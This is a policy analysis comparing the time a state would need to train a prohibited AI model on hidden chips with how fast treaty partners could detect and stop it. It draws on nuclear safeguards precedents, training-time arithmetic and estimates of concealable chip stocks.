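# Covert AI training time versus the speed of detection and response

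## What is being compared, and in what units

Governments that agree to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would have to find a secret violation and stop it before the violator benefits. Whether they could do so depends on how long a state needs to train a forbidden AI system on hidden chips, compared with how long its treaty partners need to notice, decide on a response and carry it out.

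A state that has joined an agreement against large training runs could hide 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips from its partners and use them for a run of 10^26 arithmetic operations. The run would take about 289 days on 10,000 chips and about 29 days on 100,000. A covert run is a training run that an agreement prohibits and the operator conceals, and the hidden stock is the chips the operator conceals.

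Stocks of this size are plausible. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews the methods for finding undeclared data centres and concludes that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owner works to conceal them, though the upper end would be difficult to hide. Public research has matched 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that something like a million would stay unaccounted for even after more tracing. Money is a smaller obstacle for a state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of sixteen high-end chips at about $500,000. At that price, 100,000 chips would cost around $3 billion before buildings and power.

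### Training runs and their units

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for any input. A training run sets these parameters. The computer passes a batch of data through the model, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for many batches.

Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on non-integer numbers. A training run's total FLOP measures the work done. Chip and cluster speeds are in FLOP per second, which many authors confusingly shorten to FLOPS. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, distinguish the two because a treaty could limit either the total work that goes into a model or the capacity of the machines someone owns.

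Speed is usually measured against the H100, an Nvidia chip. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 10^15. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory and networking, which also affect how well a chip trains models, but they judge that these matter less than raw speed.

No chip runs at peak speed throughout a training run, because it spends part of the time waiting for data from memory or results from other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. At 40%, the figure in the reference case, an H100 contributes 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and a single one would need almost 8,000 years to finish 10^26 operations. Developers therefore split the work among thousands of chips with fast connections between them, and it still takes weeks or months. *Verifying International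 Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) accordingly covers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months.

That much hardware is hard to hide. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts continuously, by Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, and all of that power leaves the building as heat.

### When a response comes in time

The treaty partners succeed if they stop the violator before the deadline, meaning the last moment at which stopping it still denies it the advantage it sought. Two delays use up the time until then. The detection delay (D) runs from the start of the violation to the first credible sign of it. The response time (L) runs from that sign to the moment the violation stops, and it covers both the governments' decision and the action that follows. The timeliness condition is:

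D + L < deadline

Both D and the deadline count from the start of the violation. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, makes much the same comparison in an economic model of a pause between two leading AI powers. Gan takes the time a lagging country would need to catch up with a leader that has stopped, subtracts the delay in carrying out a response, and treats the remainder as the window in which a discovery is still useful.

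The training time (T) is only part of the interval before the deadline. A violator first has to divert chips from factories, shipments or declared sites, and then build or convert a facility with power and cooling to run them. Each step can expose the violator before the first forbidden operation, for example if chips are missing from production records, a cooling plant appears on satellite images, or a contractor talks.

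Suppose that preparation takes 180 days, that the partners need 60 days to respond once they have a credible sign, and that the deadline is the end of the training run. The end of the run is the simplest choice, but the real deadline could be earlier or later. Under these assumptions, the deadline is day 209 for the run on 100,000 chips and day 469 for the run on 10,000 chips.

| First credible sign | Violation stops | 100,000 chips (run ends day 209) | 10,000 chips (run ends day 469) |
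|---|---|---|---|
| Day 100, during construction | Day 160 | In time, before training starts | In time, before training starts |
| Day 190, ten days into training | Day 250 | 41 days too late | In time, with 219 days to spare |
| Day 420 | Day 480 | 271 days too late | 11 days too late |

On these assumptions, responding takes longer than the training run with the larger stock, so the partners can act in time only if they detect the preparation. With the smaller stock, they could miss the preparation entirely and still have more than seven months after training starts to detect it in time.

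How long preparation takes depends on what already exists. A state that held back chips when the agreement began does not need to acquire any. Scher and colleagues discuss this worry as breakout time, a term from nuclear policy for the time a state needs to get from its permitted position to the prohibited result. They concede that letting AI chips exist at all may make breakout too fast for others to stop. Dismantling the chips and the industry that makes them might extend it to a decade or more, but would also end the permitted uses of AI. They chose to keep the chips and rely on verification and the will to enforce.

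### The agreements that would create the need

States would take on this problem only if they had first agreed to limit their AI programmes. Baker and colleagues explain that such an agreement would depend on verification, because a state that limits its own programme while a rival secretly continues may end up at a strategic disadvantage. It may therefore refuse any limit unless it can check that its rival is complying.

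Several groups have described possible limits. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that governments should build the technical and legal means to stop frontier AI work worldwide, and then use them. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out "Plan A", a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. According to Gan, the two countries reach agreement in 2029 and pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts. During the pause, each side declares its computing capacity, inspectors count chips, and training happens only in audited clusters.

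Supporters of Plan A are not very worried about covert projects. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, report that about 99% of AI computing capacity sits in large data centres that states could declare, and that a project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. There are two reasons to worry more. One per cent of 20 million chips is 200,000, twice the larger hidden stock in the reference case. The argument about pace is also weaker during a pause, because the open projects stop advancing and a covert project only has to pass the level they had already reached.

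The most detailed draft treaty comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. For post-training, which is further training of an existing model, the ban would start at 10^23 FLOP. They set the limits low because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous system. Some strong models from 2025 already exceeded the 10^24 limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

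The MIRI draft also covers hardware. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each party would have to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and enter it in a register. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A 29-day run fits between two updates with two months to spare, so the register by itself is a poor way to detect one. The duty to declare clusters matters more because it makes an undeclared cluster a breach before any training starts, which gives partners who find it grounds to act during the preparation. If the treaty limited only the size of training runs, a state with a secret stock of chips would arguably have done nothing wrong until it started training.

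Other proposals set the threshold higher. Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap, who also worked on that paper, and Barten list the same figure as a strict limit. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a hard cap starting at 10^27 FLOP, more than had been used to train any model at the time, with compulsory reporting from 10^25. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) uses the same two numbers, but requires developers to have a licence from 10^25.

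| Proposal | Prohibited above | Monitoring, licence or report above | The reference run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (the MIRI draft) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 100 times the limit |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP (as an example) | none given | 10 times the limit |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Legal with a licence |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Legal if reported |

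The reference run therefore violates all four proposals, though under the last two the violation is hiding the run. The time needed to reach the threshold also varies greatly between proposals. At a steady pace, the 10,000 chips that need 289 days for 10^26 FLOP would pass the MIRI limit on the third day and take almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

These writers all propose limiting computation because other states can measure it, but none of them thinks it measures danger well. Aguirre calls it a very imperfect proxy for what a system can do. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept the size of a training run as a proxy for now but expect it to become insufficient.

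No such treaty is in force. The MIRI researchers themselves wrote in 2025 that the political will for one did not exist. In May 2026 the leaders of the United States and China agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026) from Tsinghua University's CISS, but agreeing to a dialogue places no limits on either country. The historian Niall Ferguson surveyed the two countries' rivalry that June and saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between them (Ferguson 2026).

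### Fast detection and likely detection

The timeliness condition requires the probability of catching a violator early enough. This can be much lower than the probability of catching the violator at all, which is what people who assess a verification regime often ask about.

Detection can be quick and likely at a data centre that inspectors already know about. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether a power meter installed outside the chips could detect training disguised as the ordinary running of finished models. In long runs, the test caught most disguised training within a day. The best disguise still went undetected after a day about one time in seven, but it needed 93% more computation to produce the same result. This method can't be used at a secret site, because someone has to install the meter.

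For a hidden site, detection is better modeled as a small chance of discovery that recurs every month. The detection rate, h, is the chance per unit of time that a run still undetected comes to light. If h stays constant, the chance of detection by time t is 1 − e^(−ht). At a rate of 0.1 per month, or roughly one chance in ten each month, the regime has a more than 99% chance of finding the violation within five years. The chance is about 61% within the 289 days of the slower run and about 9% within the 29 days of the faster one.

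Even those figures overstate how well the regime works, because detection on the last day of a run leaves no time to respond. The sign has to come at least L before the deadline, so the chance of timely detection is 1 − e^(−h × (deadline − L)), or zero if L is longer than the whole interval. With a 60-day response, and ignoring any sign during preparation, the chance falls to 53% for the slower run and zero for the faster one. Doubling the detection rate would raise the chance for the slower run to about 78%, but the chance for the faster run would still be zero.

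## How nuclear safeguards decide what counts as timely detection

Nuclear inspectors have worked with a numerical definition of timely detection since the 1970s. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges its members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections and accounting checks, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the standard agreement, safeguards should provide "timely detection" if a state takes "significant quantities" of nuclear material out of peaceful use. The agreement does not define "timely" or "significant". SAGSI, the IAEA's standing group of outside safeguards experts, proposed figures for both in 1977. Carlson, who later chaired the group, writes in *SAGSI* that this was one of its first tasks.

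### From a quantity of material to an inspection interval

The method starts from the significant quantity, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022 edition) defines as the approximate amount of material with which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), 25 kg of uranium-235. Both figures allow for material lost in manufacturing.

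The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal bomb parts. Plutonium metal only needs shaping, whereas plutonium in spent reactor fuel needs chemical separation first, and low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment. The estimates assume the state already has every plant it needs, has tested the process with substitute materials and has built the rest of the bomb. They leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

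In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA says the time inspectors take to detect a diversion should roughly correspond to the conversion time, and sets detection goals of one month, three months and one year.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
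| The same, in unused fuel or chemical compounds | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in spent fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Suppose inspectors check a store of plutonium metal, and the state removes 8 kg the same evening. Under the one-month goal, the inspectors return on day 30 and find the plutonium missing. The state could have finished the bomb parts between day 7 and day 10. The detection delay D is therefore 30 days, but the deadline is at most 10 days, so the condition D + L < deadline fails even if the response time L is zero.

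Inspectors have a slightly better chance of detecting a diversion of spent fuel in time, because they return within three months and the state needs one to three months to make the parts. In every row of the table, the detection goal is at least as long as the slowest conversion time.

The IAEA may also relax the goals for a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work. Routine inspections at an ordinary power reactor can then fall from four a year to one, according to Nuclear Policy 101 (2025).

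### The missing time for a response

Thomas Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, accepts the estimated conversion time of 7–10 days for metal. He reconstructs the shipments of uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and concludes that Los Alamos made the last parts in nine days or less. He is puzzled that the detection goal is so much longer. He argues that even a goal equal to the conversion time would be too long, because it would leave no time for diplomatic pressure. IAEA staff could not even finish their report to the agency's Board of Governors, let alone get the matter to the UN Security Council. He would therefore bar states without nuclear weapons from holding significant quantities of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and from running the plants that can produce them.

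Gilinsky and Sokolski, in *Is the IAEA's Safeguards Strategic Plan Sufficient?* (2014), want the IAEA to distinguish between safeguarding a plant and monitoring it. Safeguarding means detecting a diversion early enough for others to prevent a bomb, while monitoring means learning about it afterwards. They argue that the IAEA can only monitor enrichment plants and the reprocessing plants that separate plutonium. In 2016, Goldston, Walker and Glaser calculated that an eighth of a large commercial enrichment plant, once reconfigured, could produce 17 significant quantities a month, which supports this view. But they were more hopeful about detection than Gilinsky and Sokolski, because instruments left running in the plant could quickly alert inspectors.

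The IAEA has practical reasons for its intervals. To measure everything in a processing plant, the operator has to stop production and clean out the equipment. This often takes longer than 7–10 days, so a full inventory every 7–10 days would leave no time for production (IAEA 1983). Most operators would accept one or two a year. Between full inventories, inspectors rely on partial inventories, seals, cameras and, at some larger plants, a permanent presence. In 1983 the agency was aiming for detection within two to three weeks for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which is shorter than its later goal of one month.

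Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, estimates that halving the significant quantity of plutonium to 4 kg, the value the US Department of Energy uses, would require inspections about twice as often. Member states would have to pay for the extra inspections, and Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows?*, says the agency already lacks the resources to meet its timeliness goals everywhere. Randomising inspections is a cheaper way to improve timeliness, because violators cannot plan to divert material just after one inspection if they cannot predict the next. Carlson reports that SAGSI came to favour randomised inspections.

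The IAEA cannot physically stop a state from diverting nuclear material, so it uses detection to raise the alarm and leaves the response to governments. In the IAEA's view, a state that expects discovery at the next inventory has little to gain from a sudden diversion, especially as it could legally leave the NPT on three months' notice. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, observed that member states increasingly valued assurance that nobody was diverting material over deterrence through early detection.

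Deterrence can work even if detection comes too late, provided the violator still fears the penalty after it has succeeded. That assumption seems weak for a state that has just acquired a bomb, and it would also be weak for one that had gained a decisive lead in AI.

### Breakout time and the 2015 Iran deal

The governments that negotiated with Iran first decided how much time they wanted for a response, then limited Iran's programme to provide it. Breakout time in this case meant the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after abandoning the limits, not including the time to build the weapon itself. The Obama administration estimated that breakout time was two to three months before the 2015 deal and wanted to extend it to at least a year.

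Breakout time depends on how much enrichment work is needed, measured in separative work units, and how fast a state can do it. By Cochran's figures, producing a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units, or 13 months at a centrifuge plant that can do 5,000 units a year. If the state starts with reactor fuel at 4% enrichment and is willing to waste some of it, it needs only about 900 units, or 65 days. A stock of low-enriched uranium can therefore shorten breakout as much as a large increase in the number of centrifuges, and the Iran deal restricted both.

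If inspectors had detected a breakout within a month, a one-year breakout time would have left governments eleven months for talks, sanctions or, as a last resort, military strikes like those of June 2025. This calculation covered known plants. It was less reassuring about hidden ones, since states had earlier taken more than three years to bring Iran's undeclared sites before the Security Council. It also applied only while the deal's limits were in force. The United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran expanded its enrichment. By March 2023, The Washington Times (2023) was reporting that US estimates of Iran's breakout time had fallen from roughly a year to much less.

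### Chips compared with fissile material

Safeguards rely on material that inspectors can find and count. The IAEA noted in 1983 that nuclear material was originally scarce, came from few places and was easy to detect and measure. Barnett and Scher argue similarly that AI chips are easy to count, come from a concentrated supply chain and are detectable in large numbers. Some IAEA tools would apply to AI fairly directly. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) matches the itemised inventory that a nuclear facility submits with a hardware inventory for data centres. She rates the feasibility of a data centre inventory as low for now because no international body has the authority to demand one.

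Chips don't emit radiation or leave traces like the uranium particles that inspectors can collect from surfaces in an enrichment plant, but they need far more power than centrifuges. According to an analysis that Cochran quotes, the 5,000-unit plant, which can make roughly one bomb's worth of uranium a year, would probably draw less than 100 kilowatts. Ten thousand H100s draw about a hundred times as much, so chips are harder to hide in this respect.

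Inspectors can count only the items they know about. NTI's *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (2020) recounts that before 1991 the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared sites but missed its secret weapons programme, because it had no procedures for finding one without obvious links to those sites. Similarly, monthly inspections of declared AI clusters would reveal within a month that chips had gone missing, but would not reveal a stock that a state had hidden before the first count.

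A larger difference is that training does not use up chips. Eighty kilograms of plutonium is ten significant quantities, and once a state has built ten bombs with it, the state needs more plutonium to build another. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips can finish the reference run in 29 days and then start another right away. Chips are more like centrifuges than plutonium, since their output depends on how long they run.

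The number of chips that counts as a significant quantity therefore depends on how long they can run before someone checks. For the reference run, it is about 96,000 H100-equivalents if checks are 30 days apart, 32,000 if they are 90 days apart, and 8,000 if they are a year apart.

These numbers would also go out of date. The IAEA has kept its figure of 8 kg for plutonium since the 1970s because the physics of fission does not change. The amount needed does vary somewhat with skill. In estimates that Cochran reproduces, a 20-kiloton bomb takes 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium at a low level of technical ability and 3 kg at a high one. Better algorithms, however, can keep lowering the computation needed for a given AI capability, and Barnett and Scher warn that the reduction may be significant. If the requirement halved, 48,000 chips could do in 30 days what had taken 96,000.

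Building a second bomb takes another significant quantity of material, whereas a trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy to another site without repeating the training. Seizing the chips after a run would prevent the next run, but the state might still have the model.

There is also no agreed figure for how much computation is dangerous. The nuclear figures are disputed too, and Cochran thinks those for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. But the proposed thresholds for prohibiting AI training differ by up to a factor of a thousand, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Barnett and Scher treat even the preliminary questions as open, including which AI activities count as dangerous and what scale of harm a regime should aim to prevent.

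Treaty partners therefore cannot apply the table of fixed quantities and deadlines to AI, but they can use the reasoning behind it. They can assume that a violator has finished its preparations, estimate the shortest time it would then need to achieve the prohibited result, and use that estimate to decide how quickly they must detect the violation. For the reference case, this means ignoring the 180 days of preparation and planning for a training run of 29 or 289 days. The shorter run is close to the one-month goal for separated plutonium, and the longer one falls within the 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium.

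The partners should follow the Iran deal, which allowed time for a response, rather than the IAEA's practice of letting detection take as long as the violation itself. If detection takes 30 days and the response takes 60, a covert run has to last more than 90 days for the partners to stop it before it ends. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that requires keeping any hidden stock below about 32,000 chips, and the partners would have to lower that ceiling as algorithms and chips improved.

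Nobody had settled how to make such estimates for AI in May 2025, when Barnett and Scher listed "compute breakout time" among their open research questions. They ask how long a state would need to build a covert data centre or produce AI chips in secret, and how the answer depends on what it already has. One of their examples is the time China or North Korea would need to make a chip comparable to the H100. A state that had to make its own chips first would also need time for training.

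## How long a training run takes on a fixed number of chips

A state that already has its chips and a site for them only has to wait for the run itself. Its length follows from a short formula:

T = C / (N × P × u)

A training run takes C / (N × P × u) seconds, where C is the total FLOP the run needs, N is the number of chips, P is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and u is the utilisation. N × P × u is the number of operations the whole cluster completes each second.

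In the reference case, each H100 performs 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so 10,000 of them perform 4 × 10^18. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 25 million seconds, or 289 days. With 100,000 chips it takes 28.9 days. Rounding the peak speed up to 10^15 makes little difference. With Nvidia's figure of 989 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit arithmetic, the run on 10,000 chips takes 293 days.

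Developers estimate C from the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Each token requires about six operations per parameter, two to calculate the model's output and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 405 billion parameters would therefore reach 10^26 FLOP after about 41 trillion tokens. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) quotes a version of the formula with eight operations instead of six. The extra two are needed when chips lack the memory to store intermediate results and must recalculate them.

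N is counted in H100-equivalents, which sources define differently. Scher and colleagues use 16-bit speed, whereas Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses 8-bit speed. An H100 counts as one under both definitions, but a chip that matches it at 16 bits and is no faster at 8 bits counts as one under the first and half of one under the second. The calculations here use 16-bit speed, although training partly in 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic could shorten a run.

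The table gives the training time at 40% utilisation for different amounts of computation and numbers of H100-equivalents.

| Total FLOP | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 5 years | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10^25 | 50 years | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days | 14 hours |
| 10^26 | 500 years | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days | 5.8 days |
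| 10^27 | 5,000 years | 79 years | 7.9 years | 289 days | 58 days |

The MIRI draft treaty lets clusters of up to 16 chips stay unregistered, and the 16-chip column helps explain why. A cluster of 16 would need five years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A thousand hidden chips would need only 29 days, so even a fairly small hidden stock matters under this treaty.

The shortest times in the table are too optimistic. For example, nobody could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 1.4 hours on 500,000 chips. A training run consists of many steps that have to happen one after another, and adding chips speeds up each step only as long as there is enough work to divide among them.

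### Predicted and actual training times

Meta's Llama 3 405B, a language model from 2024, is a good test of the formula because Meta published so much about its training. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the main training run took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on up to 16,384 H100s. With 16,384 chips, each achieved about 400 trillion FLOP per second, as in the reference case. The formula gives 67 days. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, lists the run at 89 days, a third longer.

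Interruptions explain some of the difference, but at most about a week, because Meta reports that more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training. Most of the rest is probably because Meta did not use all the chips throughout the run. Meta also lists a configuration with 8,192 chips, on which the whole run would have taken 125 days.

Meta's figure for the total chip time, 30.84 million H100-hours, supports this explanation. Over 89 days, it implies an average of about 14,400 chips, each averaging 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 35% of peak speed, with interruptions included. At 35%, the two reference runs would take 331 and 33 days. The assumed 40% therefore slightly underestimates the violator's training time, but the error is small compared with the uncertainty about how many chips it has.

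Smaller runs can be more efficient. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of whether filtering training data makes openly released models safer, reports about 15,632 H100-hours for one model, or about five days on 128 chips. Each chip averaged 558 trillion FLOP per second, a utilisation of 56%. The total was therefore about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, for which the formula at 40% utilisation gives seven days. This is a weaker test than Llama 3 because the researchers calculated the hours from the measured speed instead of timing the whole run. It still shows that 40% is well below what a small, well-tuned cluster can achieve. The practical ceiling is about 80%, since *Deep Ignorance* cites 794.5 trillion FLOP per second as the most an H100 can deliver on the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work.

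Berg and Ho (2025) also assume 40% for a much larger project. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, they calculate what a US national project could train in 100 days, then double the result to allow for 8-bit arithmetic.

### How long frontier runs last

Epoch AI has published the length and estimated computation of well over a hundred training runs. The last column below shows how many H100-equivalents each of six runs would have needed at 40% utilisation, calculated with the formula. The developers' actual chips and efficiency differed.

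| Model | Published | Total FLOP | Length | H100-equivalents implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 days | 6,400 |
| Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute) | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 180 days | 610 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 days | 14,500 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 days | 12,400 |
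| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 days | 113,000 |
| EXAONE 4.0 (LG) | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 133 days | 590 |

The four largest runs all lasted about three months, even though Grok 3 used almost 17 times as much computation as GPT-4. Developers apparently added chips rather than training for longer. Grok 3's run implies a cluster slightly larger than the 100,000 chips in the reference case, and it used three and a half times as much computation as the reference run. Some newer frontier models seem to have needed less than 10^26 FLOP.

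Falcon-180B and EXAONE 4.0 are more worrying under a treaty with a low threshold. Both exceeded the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP, and a patient developer could have trained either on the equivalent of about 600 H100s. Those chips would draw about 0.6 megawatts, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of roughly a kilowatt per chip.

Epoch AI examined 38 of the largest language models since 2020 and found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% interval: 1.3 to 1.5). Much of the increase seems to have come early. GPT-3 took 15 days to train in 2020 and GPT-4 took 95, but the largest runs in the table have hardly lengthened since.

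Epoch AI also estimates that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of a developer's time, because a developer that starts later can use better algorithms and chips. Suppose a developer wants the best model by a fixed date and starts training d years before it. A longer run does more computation but uses older technology. If technology improves at a continuous rate g per year, the useful computation is proportional to d × e^(−gd), which is highest when d = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and computing speed per dollar by a factor of 1.35. This makes g = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length 8.6 months. Given the uncertainty about these rates, the best length could be between 6.1 and 14.2 months.

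If frontier training runs kept getting 1.4 times longer each year, they would reach this limit around May 2027. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a limit of one year instead, which runs would reach around 2029 on the same trend.

The reference run on 10,000 chips takes nine and a half months, which is close to the longest run that would make commercial sense. A violator might tolerate a longer one. If it can't get newer chips in secret, it gains nothing by waiting for better hardware, and the limit based on algorithmic progress alone is about 11 months. There is little experience with language model runs of this length. The longest in Epoch AI's list is Falcon-180B, at 180 days. But OpenAI spent 296 days training a system to play the video game Dota 2, so long runs are at least possible.

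### What would slow a covert run

Large training runs break down often. The chips exchange results at every step, so a single failed chip can stop all the others. Meta recorded 466 interruptions over 54 days of the Llama 3 run on 16,384 chips. It had planned 47 of them for maintenance or changes to the run, but the other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Faulty chips caused 148 of the unexpected interruptions, faults in the chips' memory caused 72, software bugs caused 54, and network switches or cables caused 35.

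Meta coped by saving the state of the run regularly and automating the restarts. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days. A violator would need similar software and would depend on it more if it used more chips.

Meta's record averages one unexpected interruption per 2,100 chip-days. At that rate, both runs in the reference case would have about 1,400 interruptions, because each uses 2.9 million chip-days. That is about five a day on 10,000 chips and one every half hour on 100,000. If each interruption wasted ten minutes, the smaller cluster would lose 3% of its time and the larger one about a third.

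A violator also couldn't send broken chips back to the manufacturer, but this seems a fairly small problem for a run of this length. Even if every chip or memory fault of the kind Meta recorded destroyed a chip, the reference run would lose about 720 chips, which is 7% of the smaller stock and less than 1% of the larger one. A violator could set aside spares to replace them.

Losing access to the manufacturer's engineers could matter more. Meta adapted Nvidia's software for communication between chips and built tools to diagnose failures, including chips that still worked but had become slow, since one slow chip can hold back thousands of others. A state with experienced engineers could probably build such tools, but it would have to test them at full scale in secret. Hidden cooling might also slow training. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because of the midday heat,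 and a site with worse cooling would presumably slow down more.

Networking is another possible weakness, but a violator doesn't need the fastest possible connections across its whole site. Meta's cluster linked its chips at 400 gigabits per second. Within each group of 3,072, all the chips could communicate at full speed at once, but the links between groups had only a seventh of the capacity needed for that. Meta arranged the work to keep the heaviest traffic inside individual servers of eight chips. A violator may not even need to keep all its chips at one site, since developers trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters.

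If the network is too slow even for that arrangement, chips spend more time waiting and utilisation falls. Training time is inversely proportional to utilisation, so a fall in utilisation from 40% to 20% doubles training time.

| Utilisation | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 56% (as in *Deep Ignorance*) | 207 days | 21 days |
| 40% (reference case) | 289 days | 29 days |
| 35% (Llama 3, with interruptions) | 331 days | 33 days |
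| 20% | 579 days | 58 days |

Suppose again that the partners need 60 days to respond and have a one-in-ten chance of detecting the run each month. Halving utilisation raises their chance of stopping the run on 10,000 chips in time from 53% to about 82%. With the larger stock, the run still ends two days before they could respond, so they shouldn't count on poor engineering to give them enough time.

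The formula also leaves out the work before the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that AI companies first use computation to run experiments, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. If the final run took a third of the total computation, and the violator did everything on its hidden chips, the 29 days would become almost three months. Some of this work is hard to speed up with more chips. Berg and Ho mention trial runs that have to come before the large one, and suggest these may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took longer than expected.

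Some experiments would not need hidden chips. To choose the size of Llama 3, Meta trained a series of small models using between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each, then extrapolated to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. None of these small runs would have exceeded the threshold at which the MIRI draft begins requiring approval and monitoring, and sixteen H100s could finish the largest of them in about 18 days. A violator could run such experiments legally and keep the hidden chips for the final run, so it is safer to plan for the time given by the formula.

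### How many chips a state could hide

Training time depends most on the size of the hidden chip stock, and published estimates of that size are rough. The AI Futures Project estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before an agreement with the United States, a competent effort could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This estimate assumes that the United States carries out the policies in Plan A competently.

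Those percentages of the roughly 20.2 million leading AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures come to between 20,000 and 280,000 chips. The reference stock of 100,000 is within that range, and 10,000 is below it. But the AI Futures Project expects the world's computing capacity to grow before an agreement, to about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The same percentages would then come to between 200,000 and 2.8 million. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000, the largest stock in the table of training times. The AI Futures Project's researchers disagreed about covert projects while writing Plan A, and they still consider their estimates very uncertain.

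Koopmanschap and Barten use ownership records to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. They expect about a million chips to stay untraced, and treat that number as a rough ceiling. A cluster would reach that size only if one violator controlled every untraced chip, and many of those chips probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide. Smuggling makes chips harder to trace, and Kondi (2026) reports in *Covert Compute* that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China.

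In another respect, the ceiling could be too low, because a government could hide chips that belong to a known domestic company. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house only about 15% of the 20.2 million chips, so a chip's location is often unknown even when its owner is known. But the government's partners would know roughly how many chips the company had bought and could ask to see them, so the government would have to explain any shortfall.

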